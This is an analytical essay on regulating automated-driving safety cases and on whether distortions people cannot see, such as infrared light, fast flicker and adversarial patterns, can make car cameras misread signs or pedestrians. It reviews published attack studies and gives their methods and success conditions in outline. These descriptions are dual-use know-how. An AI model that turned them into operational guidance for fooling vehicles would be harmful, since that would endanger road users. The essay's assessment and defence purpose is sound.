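Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who did much of the early work on UL 4600, supports safety cases but has also documented how they go wrong. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), which he wrote with Aaron Kane and Jen Black, collects faulty arguments from safety cases they had encountered, mainly for ground vehicles. It examines several common kinds of argument, including that a system has proved itself in use, has passed many road tests or performs well in simulation. Each of these arguments can fail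 for distortions that people don't notice. A fleet may have driven millions of kilometres safely without ever encountering an infrared lamp, and a simulator that models only visible light can't reproduce one.

The wording of UN Regulation No. 185, the new regulation on automated driving, may make it harder for authorities to challenge weak evidence. In a paper dated 30 September 2026 for the drafting group's October session, the UK compared the regulation's requirements with its assessment provisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UK found some requirements with no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. The UK asked whether the drafters should keep the assessment section as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, move its contents elsewhere or remove it.

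The UK presented this mainly as a drafting problem, and it may be one. An authority can enforce a requirement that has no assessment provision, but it has to decide what counts as proof. One authority might accept a written analysis of invisible light while another demanded a track test, and the maker could argue that the regulation required neither.

Defenders of the general duty reply that the maker's choice is only the starting point. The authority may demand further tests and doesn't have to approve a car on documents alone. A presentation on CIRCABC, the European Commission's document-sharing site, shows a type approval process in which the safety management system and safety concept are assessed before track tests and validation on public roads. An assessor who doubts the filter in the infrared example could ask for a few test runs with a stronger lamp. UL 4600 also limits the maker's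 choice, since a maker that leaves out a listed topic generally has to explain why.

These powers are useful only if the authority uses them. An assessor who has never heard of infrared interference won't ask for the lamp.

### Can assessors challenge the evidence?

Assessing a safety case for a camera takes knowledge of optics, machine learning, security and driving, and few people have all four. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, a review led by Fernández Llorca (2025), began with a workshop of 21 academics from different disciplines, and a smaller group then studied each subject in depth. The researchers considered this necessary because the field is so new and complex. An approval authority would need similar expertise for every car it assesses, while competing with carmakers for the same specialists.

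End-to-end systems are harder to assess. If a conventional car runs a stop sign, an investigator can check whether the camera missed the sign, the map lacked it or the planner failed to act on it. With end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper lists concerns that people can see little of how the model decides, may have difficulty reproducing its behaviour and may not find the root cause of an accident. The smaller claims in the infrared example would also be harder to support, because the car may have no separate step for recognising signs.

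Japan proposed identifying the issues and discussing them before amending its rules. The discussion would include whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. Japan didn't rule out a general duty for cars with these systems, which leaves room for a safety case that relies more on how the whole car behaves and less on explanations of its parts.

An assessor may also be unable to get the relevant information. A carmaker often buys its ADS from another company. The UK and its approval authority, the VCA, have examined whether authorities could approve an ADS separately from the car. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they saw benefits, such as independent audits and fewer repeated assessments, but also risks that companies would withhold information and that legal responsibility would be unclear. In the infrared case, the supplier might know how the network reacts to a washed-out image,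 while only the carmaker knows which filter is behind the windscreen.

Authorities have started to set standards for assessors. In August, RDW (2026) published its requirements for technical services, the organisations that carry out assessments under the EU's regulation on automated driving. Koopman and his co-authors had argued for outside assessment in *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), both for transparency and so that lessons from one case could improve the standard. Even with a fixed test, somebody with expertise would still have to judge whether a search for adversarial patterns was thorough. But a technician could run the tests for infrared light or flicker by following a set procedure, without judging an argument.

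### Results that nobody can compare

Suppose one maker reports no missed stops in 600 approaches under a moderately strong lamp, and another reports three in 600 under a much stronger one. The second car may be safer, but nobody can tell from these figures. Bannour and colleagues warn that in security evaluations generally, if developers may meet an objective in any way they like, evaluators have to design a new assessment for nearly every product, which makes results harder to compare and reduces confidence in them.

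Buyers, cities and insurers also cannot reward the more robust car, because they have no comparable results. Authorities face a similar problem. A maker could seek approval from the authority it expects to be least demanding, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation would then accept that approval.

The UN's vehicle forum has taken a step towards more consistent decisions with a workshop on applying the new rules. The workshop first met on 15 October 2026 and will run until November 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its members can share interpretations and propose amendments, so authorities could agree on what evidence they expect for a camera exposed to infrared light, though they are not obliged to.

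Common measurements from the road could also help. The European Commission has studied indicators that might warn of danger before a crash, using recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the road user ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Authorities could use such an indicator to compare fleets, but it would miss many of the failures that matter here, such as a taxi running a stop sign when no other road user is nearby.

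Bannour and colleagues propose a compromise that combines a catalogue of set requirements for common components with further requirements from a risk analysis of the particular system. For cameras, an authority could require every safety case to address the same list of distortions, such as infrared light, flicker, compression, altered signs and adversarial patterns, and to report the strength of each one tested. Makers would still choose their own designs and argue for their own limits, but an assessor could compare two makers' answers about infrared light.

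## Whether unnoticed distortions can reach a car on the road

Some distortions that people cannot see reach the cameras of moving cars. Since 2024, researchers have used infrared and fast-flickering light to make sign-reading software misread real signs during drives at up to about 30 km/h. All of these methods weaken or fail in strong sunlight. Faint pixel patterns are much harder to deliver from the roadside. Lamp flicker that only cameras register occurs without an attacker and is probably the most common of these distortions.

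### Why faint patterns rarely survive the trip to the camera

An attacker normally needs hardware inside the car or control of its software to shift pixel values by 2/255. Yan and Yin list 50 classic attack methods and mark only two as physical. Their list focuses on digital methods, so the count reflects what researchers have studied more than what is possible.

The attacker could instead print the pattern and stick it on the sign, but printers cannot reproduce every colour exactly and a distant camera cannot resolve fine detail. The number of pixel rows N that a sign covers follows from ordinary camera geometry, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, use in their own experiment:

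N = (f × H / Z) × (R / h)

H is the sign's height, Z its distance, f the camera's focal length, h the height of the sensor and R the sensor's number of rows. With this camera, a sign 75 cm tall covers about 150 rows at 20 metres but only 40 at 75 metres. Each row therefore averages the light from about 5 mm of the sign at 20 metres and 19 mm at 75 metres. A pattern that depends on individual pixels would have to match a different grid of pixels in every frame. Changes in daylight also alter the sign's recorded brightness by far more than 2/255.

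Some distortions survive being printed and photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered pictures, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. Many still fooled it. Cruder changes survived better than those refined over many steps, probably because the camera lost the subtler detail. The printed pictures also filled much of each photograph, whereas a distant road sign would fill much less of a car camera's image.

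*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones. Roadside attackers can therefore make a visible change and hope people ignore it, or use light that cameras record but people cannot see.

### Infrared light

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Most cameras have a filter that removes it, but some car cameras are built without one to improve night vision. In images from these cameras, infrared light reflected from a sign can appear as a purple, magenta or orange patch.

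In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) aimed an infrared laser at stop signs and speed limit signs from up to 25 metres away. The laser did not have to follow the moving car, unlike earlier methods that shone light into the camera lens. They tested four cameras without filters. In the most successful indoor trials, with a stationary camera, the software misread the sign in every picture. Outdoors, they drove a car towards the sign from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h, and the software misread the sign in at least 80.5% of frames in every combination of speed and lighting. Speed limit signs were easier to disguise than stop signs.

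The daytime figure comes from tests at an average light level of 982 lux. Direct sunlight usually exceeds 100,000 lux, according to Guo and colleagues, so the tests were about a hundred times dimmer than a sunny day. Sato and colleagues accept that their method is unlikely to work in strong sunshine without a much more powerful and more dangerous laser.

The choice of classifier also mattered. When the researchers reused attacks tuned to one classifier on classifiers of other designs, all six attempts on speed limit signs worked every time, but only one of six on stop signs worked at all. The researchers suspect that the infrared patch stands out less against red. An attacker who guessed wrongly about a car's software could easily fail to disguise a stop sign.

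It is unclear how many cars are exposed, because manufacturers seldom disclose which cameras have filters. Sato and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that Tesla Model 3 cameras lack them. In their conference slides, they add that they confirmed that a commodity car, which they don't name, has no filter.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) later developed the idea with an attack that lets the attacker choose which wrong label the system assigns, instead of accepting any error. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues mounted a small spinning infrared display in front of signs. The attacker can switch it on remotely when a particular car approaches and leave the sign readable for everyone else.

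Kühr and colleagues tried this on 12 networks with a stationary camera between 5 and 20 metres away. The display fooled most of the networks at 10 metres or more, but at 5 metres most read the stop sign correctly. With the smallest version, one network misread a speed limit sign in every frame at 10 metres and in none at 5 metres. A correct reading at 5 metres may come too late to help much, since a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about a third of a second.

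They also drove a car towards a speed limit sign in an indoor car park five times, at no more than 10 km/h. The share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%, depending on the network and the run. The method works only at dawn or at night, because in daylight the camera's exposure is too short to capture the whole pattern. In a test of two networks, an infrared filter cut the share of misread pictures from 100% to zero.

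Both groups argue that the light is invisible because of its wavelength. This is a good argument, but the eye's sensitivity fades gradually towards the infrared, so a strong source near the boundary can show as a dull red glow. Kühr and colleagues report no test with observers. Their device is a motorised fan, 10 to 30 cm across, on the front of a road sign. They describe it as almost transparent when it spins, but a pedestrian standing beside it might well see or hear it. The light probably meets the strict definition of an unnoticed distortion, even if people notice the equipment.

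### Light that flickers too fast to see

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which records a picture row by row from top to bottom, so each row captures a slightly different moment. If a lamp lighting a sign changes colour or brightness between one row and the next, the picture shows stripes. People cannot perceive flicker above roughly 50 to 90 cycles a second, so when the lamp flickers faster than that, they see a steadily lit sign.

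Guo and colleagues used this effect to put coloured stripes on signs. Their system, GhostStripe, tracks the approaching car and adjusts the lamp so the stripes stay in place on the sign from frame to frame. They tested it outdoors by day with a real car and a camera from the reference design for Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. The camera could see the whole sign at distances from 32 to 10 metres.

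A basic version of the attack, which needs no access to the car, made the software misread a stop sign in 81.5% of frames on average when the attackers knew the network's internals, and in 73.4% when they could only query it. When the lamp flickered without adapting to the car, the figure was 54.5%. A second version also controlled which wrong sign the software reported, and succeeded in about 83% of frames. It requires someone to fit a sensor to the camera's wiring beforehand, for example during a service, and a person with that access could tamper with the car in many simpler ways. Guo and colleagues tested this version at about 10, 20 and 30 km/h and found no clear effect of speed.

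The results varied by sign. In a stationary test, the basic version made the software misread a yield sign in 54.8% of frames when the attacker had full knowledge of the network, but never without that knowledge, perhaps because of the sign's distinctive triangular shape. At an exposure of 1/250 of a second, the exposures of neighbouring rows overlapped so much that the stripes blurred, and the second version never produced its intended label. This method therefore needs the short exposures that Kühr and colleagues' method cannot use. It also affects only one car at a time, and bright sunlight drowns out the lamp.

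### Images that appear for a moment

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, is more direct evidence in one respect, because they tested commercial products. They showed a road sign for about half a second or less within an advertisement on a digital billboard. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the road, and a Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers, reported a sign that wasn't there. The Tesla also braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road.

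But people can see these images. Participants in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment saw each picture for only 63 milliseconds and still sorted most of the unaltered ones correctly. Anyone looking at the billboard for half a second would notice a stop sign in the advertisement. Drivers watching the road may miss it, but that doesn't make it imperceptible. A projected pedestrian is even easier to see. The products were also driver assistance systems from several years ago, and both makers have changed their software since.

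The table compares the three experiments with light that people cannot see and a moving car.

| Experiment | Drive towards the sign | Frames misread | Conditions that weaken or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, infrared laser | Outdoors, from 12 m, at 5–13 km/h | At least 80.5% | Infrared filter, probably strong sun |
| Guo and colleagues, flickering lamp, basic version | Outdoors, from 32 m to 10 m, at about 10 km/h | 73–82% on average | Long exposure, strong sun |
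| Kühr and colleagues, infrared display | Indoors, from 30 m, at up to 10 km/h | 23–98% | Infrared filter, daylight |

Higher speeds would shorten the attack. A car at 10 km/h takes about eight seconds to travel from 32 to 10 metres away, but at 50 km/h it takes 1.6 seconds. The attacker then has to fool the car for less time, but has less time to track it and adjust the lamp.

All three groups tested networks that researchers had trained on public collections of pictures, so the success rates may not apply to cars on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-reading systems and found that some worked reliably against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than the original papers suggest.

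### Were "inconspicuous" signs tested on people?

Researchers often call an altered sign inconspicuous or stealthy without asking anyone to look for the alteration. Ji and colleagues, for example, put patches along the edge of a sign so that the number or symbol stays clear, and trained a program to match each patch to the sign in colour, texture and fine detail. They report success rates of up to 90% and claim "minimal perceptibility to human vision".

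Such matching makes two pictures more alike by a computer's measure, which is a poor guide to what people notice. Ji and colleagues sensibly argue for placing patches at the edge of a sign, since drivers look at the number or symbol first. But they also point out that a patch stays up for a long time, which gives people many chances to notice it, and this applies to their edge patches too.

Guo and colleagues are more candid about their flickering lamp, writing that human awareness needs further study. They propose asking people to rate how suspicious a sign looks with no equipment, ordinary lighting, malicious flicker and stickers. This would be a useful experiment, because people who don't see the flicker may still find it suspicious that a bank of lamps is pointed at a stop sign in daylight.

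*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), by Sato and colleagues, describes a pattern disguised as dirt on the road surface and meant to mislead lane-keeping software. The paper uses a study with human participants to support its claim that drivers would not find the pattern suspicious. Studies with people are the right way to test such claims, but this one concerns changes that are visible and look harmless. Most signs described as inconspicuous were designed to be so, but whether people overlook them still needs testing.

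### Distortions with no attacker

LED traffic lights and electronic signs often switch on and off many times a second to control their brightness. People see a steady light, but a camera with a short exposure may record only the dark part of the cycle. Suppose a lamp flashes f times a second and is lit for a share d of each cycle, and the camera exposes each frame for t seconds. The share of possible starting moments at which the camera records no light at all is:

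1 − d − f × t

The chance that a camera's exposure falls entirely between a lamp's flashes is 1 minus the fraction of each cycle the lamp is lit, minus the flash rate times the exposure time. For a lamp that flashes 90 times a second and is lit for a tenth of each cycle, an exposure of one thousandth of a second gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.81, so the camera would see a dark lamp 81% of the time. If the result is zero or less, as it is at 1,000 flashes a second, the camera always catches at least part of a flash. Cameras use short exposures in bright conditions, so this failure is most likely in daylight, when the attacks with infrared and flickering light work worst.

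Taking many frames doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and a lamp flashes 90 times a second, exactly three flashes pass between frames, so a lamp that is dark in one frame is dark in the next as well. If the lamp flashes 90.1 times a second, the two drift apart by a tenth of a cycle each second, and the lamp disappears from the recording for about eight seconds at a time. Guo and colleagues mention that Baidu's Apollo uses a window of 1.5 seconds to decide the colour of a traffic light, which would be far too short to outlast an eight-second disappearance.

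Engineers already have a standard for measuring this. IEEE 2020, a standard for automotive image quality from the engineering association IEEE, includes test methods for flicker. In outline, a tester points the camera at a lamp with a known flash rate and records a series of frames. The tester then works out how much the lamp's recorded brightness varies and how reliably the camera shows it as lit. A common way to express the variation is:

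(brightest − darkest) / (brightest + darkest)

The result is 0 for a steady lamp and 1 for one that disappears completely in some frames. A camera scores 1 even if it loses the lamp in only one frame out of a hundred, so a test also needs to measure how often the lamp disappears. IEEE 2020 standardises the measurement but doesn't set a pass mark for road safety. It still gives regulators a repeatable test for a distortion that people don't notice, which they lack for adversarial patterns.

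Compression is a smaller risk. It saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice, and common methods do this in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The lost detail rarely matters when a sign is nearby. But at 75 metres, Guo and colleagues' camera would record a 75 cm sign in 40 rows of pixels, so a digit a third of the sign's height would be less than two blocks high. The loss usually shrinks as the car gets closer.

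A software update to the image processor can alter colour, contrast or sharpness in every frame of every car that receives it. The altered pictures might look the same or even better to passengers but differ from those the network learned from. When Kühr and colleagues tested attacks on stop signs, their simulation predicted different wrong labels from those in the physical tests. They attribute this largely to how the camera rendered the sign's red, which depends partly on automatic colour correction. Because the signs were under attack, this is only indirect evidence about updates.

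Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change a classifier's answer, as Azulay and Weiss showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018). One cause is that many networks shrink the picture by keeping only some of the values, and a small shift changes which values they keep. As a car moves, every object in its camera's view shifts by some pixels from frame to frame, so ordinary test drives include this distortion. Tracking can also smooth over errors that last one frame. Flicker and a faulty update are more worrying because flicker can produce the same error for seconds and a faulty update can produce it for weeks.

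### Has anyone done this on a public road?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously using an unnoticed distortion against a car on a public road. People who wanted to interfere with driverless cars have used visible methods. In 2023, for example, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This fits the argument that attackers seldom need to hide, though protesters want publicity and an extortionist might not.

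The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that attacks are rare when people cannot see them than it would be for visible attacks. If people discovered each sticker attack with a 50% chance, independently of the others, five attacks would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time, so having no confirmed cases would suggest that there had been very few. If the chance were only 2% for each attack with infrared light, 30 attacks would all stay hidden about 55% of the time, and it would take about 150 attacks for that figure to fall to 5%.

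These discovery rates are invented, and the true rate is probably higher for attacks that cause a crash. If a driverless taxi ran a clearly visible stop sign and injured someone, there would be an investigation, and the infrared light would show up as a coloured patch in the camera recording if the operator had kept it. The absence of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that unnoticed attacks have not caused many serious crashes. It is much weaker evidence about failed attempts, or about stop signs that cars ran without hitting anyone.

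Nobody has a reason to hide natural flicker, and anyone can film it. Many people have seen an LED sign flicker or go dark in a phone video. There is no serious dispute that flicker reaches cameras, but it is much less clear how often it hides a signal from a car for long enough to matter.

### Evidence that would settle it

Fleet operators could answer much of this question by searching recordings they already have. Kühr and colleagues wrote a program that checks pictures for the colour fringe their infrared display leaves. It found between 55% and 99% of attacked pictures, depending on the test, and wrongly flagged only two of about 27,000 unaltered ones. At that rate, a search of a million sign pictures would produce about 74 false alarms, which engineers could check by hand. A similar program by Sato and colleagues wrongly flagged 2.7% of unaltered daytime pictures and 6.7% of night-time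 ones, so the same search would produce tens of thousands of false alarms.

Both programs depend on how a particular sensor renders infrared light, so each operator would have to adapt them. But if such a search had even a 55% chance of finding each attack in the recordings, it would miss all of four attacks only about 4% of the time. Finding none would then be good evidence that such attacks were rare where the fleet had driven. Operators could also use the recordings to count how often one camera showed a mapped traffic light as completely dark while another showed it lit. That count would give the first useful estimate of how often flicker hides a signal.

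Recordings can't show whether a determined attacker would succeed, so somebody also has to test complete cars as manufacturers sell them. The tests should include ordinary road speeds, full sun and darkness. They should also include people at the roadside who don't know what to look for and are asked afterwards what they noticed. Before the tests, regulators could ask manufacturers which cameras have infrared filters. If all of a car's cameras have effective filters, the infrared experiments don't apply to it, and testers can concentrate on flicker.

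## Whether perception errors lead to dangerous driving

Perception errors can make a car drive dangerously, but much less often than single-frame error rates suggest. In simulations and in tests on commercial cars, most published attacks meant to hide a stop sign have failed to make the car miss it. Attacks meant to hide a pedestrian, or to make a car see a sign that isn't there, have succeeded more often. Nearly all of these tests used visible patterns, so they show how a car responds to misread frames in general. Crashes in sun glare and fog show that errors lasting many frames can get past a real car's safeguards.

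### From one wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign and a distortion affects one frame. The car's perception network gives each object it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the car ignores objects that score below a threshold. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set this threshold at 0.20 for each network it tested. At that setting, a distortion that lowered the sign's score from 0.9 to 0.3 would not make the car ignore the sign. A low threshold makes objects harder to hide but also lets through more false detections.

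If the score falls below the threshold, the tracker can still keep the sign in memory. A typical tracker starts to follow an object after a set number of detections in a row and drops it after a set number of misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists these settings as four detections and six misses for Baidu's Apollo, and three detections and five misses for Autoware, another open self-driving platform. It also cites a research tracker that drops an object only after 40 misses. At 20 frames a second, Apollo's tracker would drop the sign after 0.3 seconds and the research tracker after two seconds.

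A stored map, another sensor or a separate emergency braking system may also correct the error. If none of them does, the outcome depends on when the error ends. Vassilev and colleagues judge perception by whether the car can still stop in time, using this formula for the stopping distance in metres:

stopping distance = (s × r / 3.6) + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road surface. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. If the network misses the sign at 70 metres but recognises it at 60, the car can stop with room to spare on either surface. If it first recognises the sign at 30 metres, the car can stop in time on dry asphalt but not on wet.

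### Do wrong frames come together?

Suppose the tracker drops the sign after the detector misses it in ten consecutive frames, and the car records ten more frames before it has to brake. If an attack makes the detector miss the sign in 90% of frames, and each miss is independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the attack instead causes misses in either all ten frames or none, the chance is about 90%. For an attack that causes misses in 60% of frames, the chances are 0.6% and 60%.

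According to *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), an attack would need to succeed on over 98.3% of frames, or 59 in 60, against a tracker that drops an object after 60 missed frames in a row (two seconds at 30 frames a second). Even that rate would not be enough if frames failed independently, because the chance of 60 misses in a row would be only about 36%.

The evidence suggests that perception errors tend to occur in consecutive frames, mainly because they depend heavily on distance. Wang and colleagues filmed a stop sign carrying one published attack and gave the video to YOLOv5, a widely used detector. The detector missed the sign in every frame beyond 35 metres and in 52% of frames between 25 and 30 metres, but in almost none between 5 and 20 metres. The average miss rate, 41%, is far from the rate at most distances. Neighbouring frames also show nearly the same scene, and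 an infrared patch or a dark traffic light can last through many of them. Some errors will still appear and disappear between frames, since a shift of one pixel can change a network's output.

Detection failures in consecutive frames help an attacker only if they happen at the right distance from the sign. In this example, they happened while the sign was far away, which left the detector about 15 clear metres in which to recognise it.

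### Simulated drives

Few researchers have checked how a car drives after its perception network makes a mistake. Shen and colleagues found that only 16 of the 63 evaluations they surveyed tested a whole driving system. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the most studied kind, the share was 7.4%.

They then tested three stop-sign attacks in a simulator, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. One attack made the detector miss the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres of it, but made the car overrun the stop line only at 10 mph. The other two attacks never caused an overrun. The car had usually detected the sign from farther away, and its tracker still had the sign on record when the detector began to miss it. At 10 mph the car spent longer close to the sign, so the misses lasted long enough for the tracker to drop it.

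In a similar test with real pictures, Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with published attacks on them, set them up beside a road and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often the detector missed the sign in each stretch of road, then made a simulated car miss it at the same rates. The car had a tracker, route planning from Apollo, and ordinary speed and steering controls. They tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per pairing at each speed. On average, the attacks fooled the detectors in between 5% and 71% of frames, but the car stopped properly in all 150 runs.

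The 71% figure also overstates that attack's effect. It is an average that includes distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2, an old detector, couldn't detect even an unaltered sign, and it counts all those misses as successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

The simulation may have underestimated the danger because it treated misses within each stretch of road as independent. This probably doesn't explain all the zeros. A car at 30 mph had to start braking about 15 metres from the sign, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Even if all the misses had fallen in the same approaches, the detector would have missed the sign throughout that stretch in only about one approach in ten.

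Braking strength matters more. The zeros come from runs with firm braking, at about 6 metres per second squared. When Wang and colleagues reduced this to 3.4, the car had to recognise the sign from farther away, where the attacks work better. At 35 mph, one of the attacks then made the car overrun the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's.

Wang and colleagues also redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake. They tested original and redesigned versions of a published T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from a detector. The table gives the share of simulated runs that ended badly, with a range where results differed between detectors. For the redesigned sign attacks, they left out cases in which the car could overrun an unaltered sign.

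| Speed | Overran stop line, original attacks | Overran stop line, redesigned attacks | Hit pedestrian, original pattern | Hit pedestrian, redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0% | 10–100% | 0–20% | 50–70% |
| 30 mph | 0% | 80–100% | 10–100% | 80–100% |
| 35 mph | 0% | 100% (one detector) | 60–100% | 90–100% |

The original T-shirt pattern produced the most worrying results in the table. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs overall, even though nobody had designed the pattern to defeat a tracker or a braking system. But the simulated car relied only on its camera, and the attackers had full knowledge of its network.

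An attacker can also target the tracker. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* describes an attack that makes the tracker predict the wrong position for an object, so that the tracker can't match the object with later detections. On average, the attack needed to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames. A tracker therefore protects well against attacks that only hide an object, but some other attacks can defeat it with a short run of wrong detections.

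### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested four cars, with results much less favourable to attackers. The researchers used four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the makers not to reveal which model they left out or which result belongs to which car.

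The researchers drove each car at 5 mph across the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, towards stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They used patterns from three published attacks, each prepared on two substitute networks. Since not every car recognises both signs, there were 30 combinations, and they tested each one three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign to its driver when it should have.

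The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar networks. Three tries per combination are too few to rule out occasional success, since an attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three tries about a third of the time.

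The researchers think the rate is low partly because many cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars treated the sign as present until they had passed the spot where it had stood. An attack on such a car has to hide the sign during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign even if it recognizes it only briefly.

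However, memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars. All six attacks on the stop sign failed against the only car that didn't keep the sign in memory, while two succeeded against a car that did. Differences between the networks themselves probably matter at least as much.

The effect of memory is easy to calculate. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rate in each stretch. If the stretches are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is:

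f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

The researchers applied this to three attacks whose designers had full knowledge of the network. One attack succeeded in 87% of frames but only 45% of approaches. The other two succeeded in 57% and 48% of frames but in less than 7% of approaches.

The same formula suggests that a test at 5 mph is unusually hard on the attacker. If a car needs one second to register a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding it in each second, the attack hides the sign throughout a 50-metre approach about 9% of the time at 5 mph. At 30 mph the approach lasts less than four seconds, and the attack succeeds about 68% of the time. Driving slowly gives the car more chances to recognise the sign, which helps if the car then keeps the sign in memory. Shen and colleagues found the opposite effect of speed because their simulated car had a tracker that deleted the sign after a while, and driving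 slowly left more time for that to happen.

The tested cars only display detected signs to a driver. An ADS might also have a map or a better network, so it might stop at a sign that the tested cars failed to display.

### Signs that are not there

Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, because the car has to be fooled only once. With the same symbols, the chance that a fake sign succeeds is:

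1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an approach has five stretches and the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each, it hides a real sign in about 3% of approaches but creates a false one in about 97%.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made pictures that resemble logos or street art but that networks classify as road signs. When they drove two commercial cars past the pictures, the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. In a simulator, a car stopped needlessly for a false stop sign in all ten runs, but never stopped for three pictures made with earlier methods. The network mistook the new picture for a stop sign from as far as 30 metres away, which gave the car time to react.

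A rule about distortions that people don't notice would not cover the attack that has worked best so far on commercial cars, because its pictures are in plain view. Ma and colleagues showed examples to 121 people; 21% thought they saw a real sign, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

A needless stop is usually less dangerous than a missed sign, though it could cause a rear-end collision on a fast road. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2026 because the unexpected braking had posed little hazard to drivers. This is mildly reassuring about false detections in general, but those cars had drivers who could press the accelerator, and no attacker was choosing where they braked.

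### Lidar and end-to-end driving

Lidar should make it harder to hide a pedestrian from a self-driving car, because it measures shape, which a pattern on a T-shirt doesn't change. Wang and colleagues consider checking cameras against lidar promising but not a fundamental defence. They cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues on physical attacks that evade both sensors at once.

Curran and colleagues describe an attack from inside the car, in which the attacker added code to the firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) and altered incoming sensor data. In Apollo 7.0, this caused emergency braking or collisions, whether the system used lidar alone or combined it with cameras. Combining sensors therefore does not guarantee protection against an attacker who can change their data. An attacker who can only shine a lamp at the camera has a harder task, at least with pedestrians and vehicles.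 Curran and colleagues add that researchers seldom establish how wide a range of driving situations an attack would make dangerous.

End-to-end systems may have fewer places where a separate check can catch an error. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the network in OpenPilot, a driver assistance system sold to the public. This single network takes camera images and produces lane positions, the distance to the vehicle ahead and a driving plan. The attacks altered the part of each recorded frame that showed the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle was less than 20 metres away, the strongest attack changed the estimated distance by 34 metres on average, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. At longer distances, the strongest attack caused errors of about 8 metres.

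If the error makes a gap of 15 metres look like 49, the car has no apparent reason to brake. But the frames came from recorded drives, so a wrong estimate could not affect later frames. On the road, the vehicle ahead would look larger on camera as the car got too close, and a separate radar might trigger emergency braking.

In a car with separate stages, engineers can add a rule that rejects any distance that jumps by 34 metres between frames. An end-to-end network may have to learn a similar check in training. So may a vision-language driving model, which feeds camera images to a language model that can describe the scene and help decide what to do. These models are large, and if one handled only two frames a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel 7 metres on each wrong answer. Makers can reduce the danger by keeping emergency braking outside the model.

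### Crashes from ordinary perception failure

The clearest evidence that perception errors cause crashes comes from natural conditions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver assistance system, despite its name. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after a car using it killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall.

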